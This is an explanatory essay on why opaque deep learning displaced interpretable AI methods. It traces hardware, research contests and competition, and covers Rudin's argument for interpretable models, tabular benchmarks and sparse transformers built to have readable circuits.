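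Deep learning's victory in the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest attracted much more attention than one research team's four wins with neural networks in computer vision contests over the previous sixteen months or so. Dotan and Milli think the size of ImageNet was an important reason. In 2010 it had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, while the better-established PASCAL VOC contest had fewer than 20,000 images in 20 categories. The 2012 result persuaded researchers that they could make progress by using more data and computation. They then built software and chips for this approach, which made neural networks still more attractive.

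Ranking models by accuracy alone can also put interpretable methods at a disadvantage. Dotan and Milli point out that someone who cares most about accuracy may use deep learning and try to explain it afterwards, while someone who considers interpretability essential may choose a model that is easier to inspect. But rivalry isn't necessarily why people rank models by accuracy. A lone developer looking for a cure for a disease would also care a great deal about whether its model's predictions were right.

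### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks mostly multiply large matrices (tables of numbers). Ordinary processors were bad at this because the numbers had to pass between processor and memory through a single channel.

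Graphics processing units, or GPUs, solved this problem by accident. Chipmakers had designed them for video games and animation, which also require many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker worries that specialised chips now make it harder to try other approaches. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for uses that already have a market. Capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. A legible method that relied on other kinds of calculation would probably run badly on those chips too.

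But capsule networks are neural networks too, so this example doesn't show that hardware favours opacity. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that hardware designed for transformers, the networks behind most language models, could hold back text diffusion models. Those models, which usually produce a passage by refining all of it over several steps, are also opaque. Chips suit particular kinds of calculation, and a hardware lottery can easily decide between two opaque methods.

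Legible methods have also had hardware and software that suited them. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most mainstream AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which apply written rules to stored knowledge. The leading AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited that work and made neural networks awkward to program. Some specialised computers of the 1980s also suited it, including those from Japan's fifth-generation project. Symbolic AI still lost its lead, but its supporters could reply that those machines never had a mass market to pay for decades of improvement, whereas millions of people bought graphics chips to play games.

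### Whether developers passed up something better

Lock-in is harmful only if people gave up a better alternative. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised this objection to the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had called QWERTY inefficient because its inventor arranged the letters to stop early typewriters from jamming. He also cited a report that typists were 35% faster on the Dvorak keyboard of 1932.

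In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. The US Navy had reported impressive results during the Second World War, but its trial was badly designed, and August Dvorak appeared to have been involved in it. A more careful government trial in 1956 found no good reason to retrain typists. If Dvorak is hardly better than QWERTY, typists have lost very little, however entrenched QWERTY is.

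Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished choices that people merely regret from mistakes they could have avoided. A technology may turn out worse than an alternative even though nobody could have known this at the time. The choice is an avoidable mistake only if people could have known about the better option and switched to it at a reasonable cost.

Suppose a legible method would eventually have caught up with neural networks, but nobody could have known this in 2012. A developer without rivals might then have chosen neural networks for the same reasons as everyone else, which is a problem for the view that competition is to blame. But that developer would have been under less pressure to drop the other methods, so it might have discovered its mistake.

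Nobody has a legible system with the general abilities of today's best language models, so opaque deep learning can't be tested against a rival the way QWERTY can be tested against another keyboard. Such a system may be impossible, or competition may have left too little money and talent to build one. Hooker admits that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

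A further difficulty is that the designers of graphics chips wanted better games and had no interest in opaque AI. According to the OECD essay, other AI techniques might have prevailed without these chips, which would make deep learning's success partly an accident of the games industry. But a developer without rivals could have bought the same cheap chips and found that neural networks ran well on them. Competition between AI developers became more important later, when companies such as Google and Nvidia began designing chips for neural networks. Competition is therefore a better explanation of why the alternatives stayed behind than of how neural networks first got ahead.

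## How deep learning came to dominate research

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) hold competition largely responsible for the dominance of deep learning. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and estimated how many papers researchers published on different methods between 1993 and 2018. The competition they describe began as a contest for government grants, long before technology companies competed over AI.

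### Grants by contest

The US government set up DARPA, its military research agency, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. DARPA soon became the main patron of American AI research, and for decades it gave elite groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Most of the leading figures in those groups worked on symbolic systems. In the 1980s DARPA committed another billion dollars because it was worried about Japan's fifth-generation project. Rivalry between states therefore led the US to fund some thirty years of work on systems whose rules people could read, so such rivalry does not always favour opacity.

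Those systems disappointed their backers for technical reasons. Programs that solved small puzzles failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew exponentially. Expert systems also made serious errors when their developers left something out. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the connection between sex and that disease. By the late 1980s most of the funding had gone.

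Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way to see immediately what the agency was getting for its money. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings the programs had not processed before. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods.

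Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a Carnegie Mellon program that used written rules and a hidden Markov model from the research company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the hidden Markov method as "dumb engineering". The model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive sounds in a word. It contains the probability that each state follows another and that each state produces a given stretch of sound. It learns these probabilities from recordings, then searches for the words that best account for a new recording.

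BBN's model won by a small margin. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and this time the model beat the rule-based program decisively. According to Koch and Peterson, the result surprised everyone involved and settled a question that years of theoretical argument had left open.

The contests spread to other parts of AI, and conferences began to run their own. Predictive accuracy gradually became the main measure of progress, and a paper almost had to report a record score to be published at a leading conference. Earlier papers had often included a learning curve, which plots a program's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from, so a method could earn credit for needing little data. Tables of accuracy scores largely replaced these curves.

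However, the contests did not immediately produce opaque systems. An engineer can say what each probability in a hidden Markov model stands for, which no one can do for most weights in a neural network. Researchers also kept using a variety of methods for another twenty-five years. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, both fairly easy to inspect, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s. Support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the widest gap between them, followed in the mid-1990s. Koch and Peterson say that all the main methods, including neural networks, were reasonably competitive on accuracy, given the data and computers of the time. Ranking methods by accuracy therefore could not yet produce a single winner.

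### AlexNet

Deep learning came to dominate research after AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Each program could make five guesses at what a picture showed, and AlexNet missed the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, which Yann LeCun built in 1989. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and its makers trained it on graphics cards. Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning won because it could make better use of large datasets and faster chips than other methods could. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson at least as well as it fits an explanation based on competition.

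The contest's choice of pictures probably didn't decide the result. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. But this comparison doesn't test Dotan and Milli's argument that ImageNet's size favoured deep learning, because ImageNot is just as big. It also covers only neural networks, so it doesn't show how a more readable method would have done.

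From 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson point out that, because the field was growing fast, the other methods' share of it shrank. They think contests made this worse, since the safest way to publish a record score was to slightly improve the current best system. Companies had a similar reason to be cautious. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

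The level number also means that researchers kept working on the other methods at about the same pace as before. They produced nothing that matched deep learning on images or speech, so the alternatives didn't fall behind simply because everyone abandoned them. But the alternatives were competing with a method that was receiving many times more money and talent than before.

Some researchers objected openly to the trend. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in an award speech at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, because people understood so little about why it worked. LeCun replied that sticking to methods with good theory, when others worked better, was like looking for lost keys under a street light. Someone with no competitors could hold either view.

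### Whether research became narrower

Koch and Peterson chose a few methods and followed them over time. Klinger and colleagues instead measured the variety of AI research as a whole. They started with all 1.84 million articles posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, and picked out those about AI from their categories and the wording of their abstracts. A topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, then gave them about 560 usable topics. They measured the variety of these topics in three ways:

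- **Balance** depends on how evenly papers spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, and a higher total means less variety. Ten equal topics give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. One topic with 55% of the papers and nine with 5% each give 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325.
- **Weitzman diversity** adds up how different the topics are from one another, and ignores how many papers each one has.
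- **Rao–Stirling diversity** uses both kinds of information. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

If 99% of papers were about neural networks and 1% covered all the older methods, Weitzman diversity could still be high, but the other two measures would show little variety.

Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, then stalled from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and also levelled off in most versions. The pattern was broadly the same when the researchers changed the topic model or their definition of AI, or took an equal number of papers from each year. Some of these alternative analyses showed a decline at the end.

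By these measures, AI research became more varied while deep learning took over. This is probably because a field can cover many topics with one method, as when some people use neural networks to translate and others use them to read medical scans. The trends for particular groups of topics are more relevant to opacity. Topics typical of symbolic AI lost ground, and statistical methods other than deep learning declined slightly from the mid-2010s.

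Klinger and colleagues then compared research involving companies with all other research. From the papers published after 2015, they drew equal random samples, 1,000 that involved a company and 1,000 that did not, because a larger sample would tend to cover more topics. They repeated this 30 times for each comparison. Company research was less diverse on every version of every measure. It concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning, and paid less attention to symbolic methods, health and the social effects of AI.

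A second test gave much weaker results. The researchers took 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, and used regressions covering 2018 to 2020 to estimate whether companies were narrower than other organisations that published as much. They ran 18 versions. Companies came out narrower in 15 of them, but the t-values, which compare each estimate with its uncertainty, put only five past the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. (The published table has at least one star beside all 18, which would mean that every one passed a looser 10% threshold. The t-values don't bear this out.)

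Half of the regressions include a separate baseline for each organisation. No organisation changes between company and non-company in the data, so these regressions can't properly separate the effect of being a company from the organisation's baseline. Of the nine regressions without these baselines, only two have results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

Some of the narrowest organisations were universities. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were in the same group as Google and Microsoft, though with wide margins of error. These universities also collaborate a great deal with companies, which may have influenced what they study. Alternatively, competition for prestige may push leading universities and companies towards the same topics. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

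### Measurements since 2020

Later studies use other measures and disagree about when the narrowing began. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They found that the topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal after that, whereas Klinger and colleagues found that variety kept growing until 2017. The choice of papers may explain some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues included many journals and went back to 1990, while 94% of the AI papers in Klinger and colleagues' study date from after 2012.

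Research has since shifted very quickly toward language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. In 2022, fewer than 340 papers had a keyword that mentioned language models, or less than 4% of that year's total. In 2025, 3,720 did, or about 19%. The share is much higher at the main language conferences, where papers about large language models made up more than 60% of the total by 2024, according to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025).

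*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the words and technical terms in scientific papers. It reports that computer-science papers have become more similar as researchers concentrate on deep learning and generative AI. The similarity among papers in physics and mathematics has stayed almost the same. Some of the similarity between papers comes from their format, so raw comparisons of wording can exaggerate how similar their subjects are.

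Most of this recent narrowing took place within deep learning. At ACL, a leading language conference, papers on neural machine translation peaked in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, while papers on large language models multiplied. Both topics involve neural networks, and readable methods had fallen out of favor well before this shift.

### The part that companies played

Companies write a minority of AI papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers 44,832 AI preprints from 2025 and identifies the authors' institutions for 28,370 of them. About 65% of these 28,370 preprints had only academic authors, 9% had only company authors and 26% had both. The proportions were almost the same in 2024. Companies directly fund an even smaller share. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 0.6% of papers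 at leading AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, and that the main funders were public and non-profit bodies.

Those figures understate the companies' influence. Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving a company received about twice as many citations as other papers, and still received more after the researchers controlled for topic and year. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found that academics who worked on deep learning were more likely than others to move to industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight to industry. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that papers written only by university authors have made up a stable majority of the 100 most cited machine-learning papers since 2010.

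Researchers also disagree about whether companies are less innovative than universities. Koch and Peterson suggest that they are. But a 2024 study, listed in a table of earlier work in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), found that papers by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited.

The order of events is a stronger argument against blaming commercial rivalry. AlexNet came from a university, and so did Theano and Caffe, the first software frameworks for deep learning. Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, after neural networks had beaten other methods on accuracy. Some companies were involved earlier. LeNet came from Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone company, and Google founded its Google Brain group in 2011. But large companies did most of their spending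 later. By 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI, compared with about $6 billion of research spending by the US government.

### How neural networks survived

Competition on benchmarks had earlier worked against neural networks. Zhou and colleagues found that the multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, was the largest topic in AI research in the early 1990s but gradually lost its lead. According to Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, support vector machines then did better on the benchmarks of the day, so most researchers moved to them. A 1997 paper on long short-term memory, a type of neural network later used in voice assistants, attracted little notice for about a decade. Researchers also had neural methods for machine translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s.

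Lotfi and colleagues credit the survival of neural networks to researchers who kept working on them after institutional support moved elsewhere. Some public funding continued, however. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its funding from governments, supported a small programme on neural computation led by Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group later built AlexNet.

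Neural networks survived those years partly because some people with secure posts and patient funders could ignore the rankings. If competition had been stronger, the method might have died out. This is evidence against the view that competition selected an opaque method, since people partly sheltered from competition developed the one that turned out to be the most opaque. The same history is somewhat encouraging for legible methods, because it shows that an approach can trail for twenty years and still win, though nobody knows whether a legible method would have succeeded with the same support.

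On this record, competition between researchers for grants and publications contributed much more to deep learning's dominance than competition between companies did. Commercial rivalry helps explain why neural networks grew so large after 2012, but not their first victories. The research contests were only part of the cause, since a developer without rivals would also have cared about accuracy. But it could have kept funding the less accurate method, whereas under DARPA's rules the grant went to the winner.

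### If the judges had also scored legibility

Suppose the judges had added a legibility bonus to each accuracy score, with the full bonus for a fully readable method and none for an opaque one. A readable method would then have won whenever the bonus was larger than its shortfall in accuracy. In 1987 a small bonus might have put Carnegie Mellon's rules ahead of BBN's model, but a year later the bonus would have had to be much larger.

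AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate about 11 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Its closest competitors were not very interpretable either, because they combined thousands of hand-designed measurements of each picture. If the judges had offered a bonus for interpretability, and had given the runner-up half of it and AlexNet none, the full bonus would have had to be worth about 22 points to change the result. By 2015 the best networks had an error rate below 4%, so the bonus would have had to be about twice as large, unless the older methods had also improved.

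A legibility score would have made the most difference in the 1990s, when several methods were about equally accurate. Decision trees would probably have ranked above neural networks, and the developers of decision trees would have had a better claim to grants and students during the twenty years before large datasets and cheap graphics chips arrived. Readable methods might have been stronger by 2012 as a result, but research on neural networks, which already had trouble getting support, might have ended.

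The judges would have needed a way to measure legibility, which is much harder than counting correct words. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the task determines whether a program has recognised a bird in a photograph, while people have to agree on what makes a system interpretable, and so far they haven't. If judges counted rules, for example, a team could win with a few rules that each concealed a long calculation. A panel of experts could have judged each program as a whole, but DARPA had already tried relying on impressions. Before the contests, its programme managers judged progress partly by how nervous researchers seemed when presenting their work.

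## The view that interpretable models can match opaque ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks interpretable models can often do a job as well as opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. If an interpretable model would have worked just as well, neither the task nor competition for accuracy explains why a developer built an opaque one.

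Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns people can understand, such as age, income or the number of missed payments. She argues that on such data, deep neural networks and boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees) often predict no better than a simple weighted sum or a short list of rules, provided somebody has prepared the data well. She focuses on high-stakes decisions about bail, medical treatment and credit, and when she wrote, she had not come across one that needed an opaque model.

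### DARPA's chart

Rudin criticises a chart that DARPA used in 2016 to launch its programme on explainable AI. A 2016 article in Nautilus describes how David Gunning, the programme manager, used the chart to summarise the supposed trade-off. It showed deep networks as the least understandable methods, with decision trees and rule-based systems at the other end. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubts that it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

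A comparison of this kind assumes fixed data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods they tried performed within 1% of each other on fixed data. They improved performance much more by using their models' results to find and correct faults in the data.

Nautilus reports a medical case where the most accurate models would have been dangerous to use. A team in Pittsburgh tried several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications, and neural networks were the most accurate. But a readable set of rules, learned from the same records, included one for sending patients with asthma home. These patients had done well only because the hospital always put them in intensive care. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could have seen it in their weights.

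### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that do almost as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

where L is the error on the training data and θ is the extra error that the developer will accept.

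Suppose a bank has records of 100 borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted. (The figures are invented.) It builds a rule list, in which each rule applies only to borrowers whom the earlier rules did not cover:

1. If the borrower has missed two or more payments, predict default. This covers 30 people, of whom 24 defaulted.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed half of income, predict default. This covers 15 people, of whom 10 defaulted.
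3. Otherwise, if the account is less than a year old, predict default. This covers 3 people, of whom 2 defaulted.
4. Otherwise, predict repayment. This covers 52 people, of whom 4 defaulted.

The full list makes 6 + 5 + 1 + 4 = 16 mistakes. Without the third rule it makes 17, with only the first it makes 22, and with none it makes 40. Rudin's approach minimises the error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.02, the totals for zero, one, two and three rules are 0.40, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.22, so the bank keeps two rules. The third would remove only one mistake per hundred cases, and at this λ a rule must remove more than two to lower the total.

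Suppose the best model of any kind is a neural network that makes 15 mistakes. If the bank will accept two more mistakes, θ is 0.02 and the Rashomon set includes both the network and the two-rule list.

Semenova and colleagues explain why a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. They assume that every complicated model has a simple one close to it, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower tree that makes nearly the same predictions. If the good models are numerous and differ widely from one another, many of them will be close to a simple model that is also good. The argument fails if the simple models are not close enough.

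Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that noise makes large sets of good models more likely. When chance partly determines the outcome, no model can predict it well, and a complicated model easily learns random patterns in the training data. Developers can also check with little effort whether the set is likely to be large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different methods on the same data, since similar scores suggest that a simple model could do as well.

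Finding that model may still take a lot of work, because the number of possible rule lists grows exponentially. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called CORELS that calculates the best result any extension of a partial list could achieve. If that result is worse than that of a list it already has, it discards all the extensions at once. CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it optimal within about ten minutes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the smallest models took significantly longer to train, a delay that a developer without rivals could easily accept.

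### Predicting who will be arrested again

CORELS produced a well-known rule list from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Angelino and colleagues ran ten tests, each time building a list like this from part of the data and testing it on the rest. They found the lists about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool that American courts use. Rudin reports that the CORELS model and COMPAS also have similar rates of false positives and of false negatives.

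COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For a model that needs only age, sex and prior offences, the figure is about 3%.

However, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, so its failure to beat three rules shows little about neural networks. CORELS also matched random forests, which is more relevant because random forests combine the votes of many decision trees and are hard to read even when nothing about them is secret.

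Rudin thinks profit helps explain why courts still pay for COMPAS. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but nobody would pay repeatedly for three rules that fit on a card. She adds that customers could work out a very simple secret model from its outputs, which gives the seller a reason to make it complicated. If so, commercial rivalry encourages opacity from scale as well as from secrecy. This argument about incentives does not show that any company has done so.

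She also blames academic training, which teaches researchers deep learning but not interpretable methods. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) claims that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, held a public contest in explainable machine learning. According to *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), the contest's dataset covered about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and recorded whether each had fallen at least 90 days behind on repayments. Rudin says the organisers did not expect an interpretable model to be accurate enough, so they told entrants to build an opaque one and explain it afterwards.

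Her team at Duke entered an interpretable model anyway. It adds up separate contributions from groups of variables and was right 73.8% of the time. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, scored 73.1%, boosted trees 72.3% and an eight-layer neural network 72.2%. These scores varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so the order means little. Rudin and colleagues later found a decision tree with only seven end points that was right about 72% of the time.

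A team from IBM submitted a model made of two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that it was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, and that it took first place in FICO's empirical evaluation. FICO gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model had predicted, which is one practical way to score legibility.

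Rudin and colleagues think the credit applicants in the contest data were unusually difficult to predict, which suited Rudin's case because, according to the theory, simple models should do best on noisy problems. Duke's own paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), also asks whether FICO would want to release a readable model when it could benefit from a "secret sauce".

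### When lenders have to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. A lender can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. Because the rule covers every lender, a lender that chooses a model that can supply reasons doesn't lose customers to a less scrupulous rival. A similar rule for AI could keep developers that choose interpretable models from losing out to competitors that don't, which a voluntary agreement often can't do.

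The rule also affects which models are practical. Lenders must justify refusals but not approvals, so Rudin suggests a model made of alternative grounds for refusal, such as a recent late payment combined with a high share of late accounts. The model could contain hundreds of grounds, but the lender would need to show an applicant only one that applied. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a program finds a similar reason for one applicant's high-risk rating, and the model had given that rating to all 700 earlier applicants who met the same conditions. Even readable models may need such software. *No silver bullet* argues that people reading reasons off a decision tree by eye can include many conditions that made no difference.

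The law requires lenders to give reasons, but they can try to do so with a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model, as FICO's contest invited entrants to do. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* says that finance has widely resisted opaque models, and that a federal bank regulator included this caution in its guidance on model risk. The legal requirement therefore made opaque models less convenient but did not forbid them.

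Some buyers choose readable models without being forced to. Nautilus describes a case in which IBM offered an insurance company a neural network or a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

### Tables in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks are less favourable to Rudin's claim. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM adds up a separate curve for each variable, and sometimes for pairs of variables, so people can inspect each curve. The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one method will beat the other (*Lost in Aggregation*, 2026). Improvability is the average share of a method's error that a developer could remove by switching to the best method for each dataset. The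 figures below are for tuned versions that average several models.

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | No | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | Yes | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | Yes | 919 | 30.6% |

By the standard Elo formula, a 240-point gap means that LightGBM should beat the EBM about 80% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−240/400)) ≈ 0.80. Elo ratings don't reflect how wide each win is, but the opaque methods also have better improvability scores.

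Neural networks have since moved further ahead. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is a foundation model for tables, trained in advance on a huge variety of artificial tables. It takes in the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo of 1866 on TabArena, against 1474 for RealMLP and 1404 for LightGBM. These are the company's own figures, and Nick Erickson, the first author of TabArena, helped to develop the model. But competitors' results also favour foundation models. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), from the developers of one such model, reports that their model ranks fourth among 109 entries, behind LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular and one other. Ordinary neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on large tables and on data that change over time, but those networks are opaque too.

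Such models seem to lose little accuracy when they are made partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a tabular foundation model that predicts by a weighted vote among past cases, with weights that anyone can see. Its average accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.87%, compared with 83.33% for the strongest opaque version. However, nobody can read the neural network that works out how similar the cases are. *XNNTab* (2025) presents another partly rebuilt network, which its developers call interpretable. It matches boosted trees on some datasets and does slightly worse on others.

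Interpretable models therefore no longer match the best opaque ones on tabular data in general, though they may still do so on noisy problems like predicting credit risk and rearrest. Rudin has now narrowed her claim in this way, saying in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) that neural networks have made no real difference to many noisy problems. TabArena can't settle this, because it mixes noisy datasets with some that the best models predict almost perfectly. Interpretable models may also trail because they get less money and attention, and *Stop comparing spells* argues that this is often the reason.

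### Images, sound and language

Rudin's argument is weakest for data in which a single input means almost nothing by itself. A missed payment is evidence about a borrower, but the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in deciding whether a photograph contains a chair, and a slight movement of the camera changes nearly every pixel. A short list of rules about pixels would be easy to read but useless for recognizing objects. The same is true of the individual numbers in a sound recording. Rudin accepts that the choice of method matters much more for such data, and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

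She and her colleagues have tried to make image networks readable in another way. Their network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. But people can follow only the last steps, because ordinary network layers still turn the pixels into the features the network compares.

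In 2025 Rudin attributed the difference between tables and images to noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, whereas two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. She groups language with images and acknowledges that very complex neural networks dominate both. Yet predicting the next word is noisy too, since several words could often follow, and large networks are still far better at it than simple models. Her argument therefore needs not only noise but also simple models that come close to the complicated ones, and nobody has found a short list of rules that comes close to a language model. Researchers who want interpretable language models usually start from a neural network and restrict its form.

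## What interpretability costs in language models

Two projects have measured what developers give up when they restrict a language model so that people can read it, and their results differ widely. Researchers at OpenAI trained small models that need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The company Guide Labs trained a much larger model and claims to have given up little to make it readable. Both projects started from a transformer, but OpenAI's researchers removed almost all of its connections, while Guide Labs left most of the network unchanged and added a readable layer near the end.

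### A transformer with few connections

A neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. This may be because the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron carries pieces of many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent it by making connections scarce.

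Researchers trained transformers on Python code by gradient descent. After each step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until the sparsest models had about one weight in 1,000 left. A connection whose weight is zero has no effect, so a neuron that could have had thousands of inputs ended up with a handful. With so few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

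The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task was to close a list with one bracket or two, and another was to tell whether a variable held a set or a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else held at its average activity. They did the same with an ordinary transformer that predicted code about equally well. On average, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller.

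The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. In Python, a string (a piece of quoted text) has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

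A later layer contains an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It uses the first neuron to score each earlier position, then averages the second neuron's values over those positions, giving the most weight to those with high scores. The opening mark gets by far the highest score, so the head copies the mark's type to the end of the string. A positive average makes a double mark more likely, and a negative average makes a single mark more likely. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

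The researchers used their understanding of another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is inside another list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute that average and make the model wrongly close a nested list with a single bracket. Both the model and ordinary transformers of similar ability made this mistake. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

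The researchers chose these circuits because they looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they knew which task to look for. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could have found it without knowing the task. The bracket circuit has about 1,500 such connections, and they think it would be hard to trace without that knowledge.

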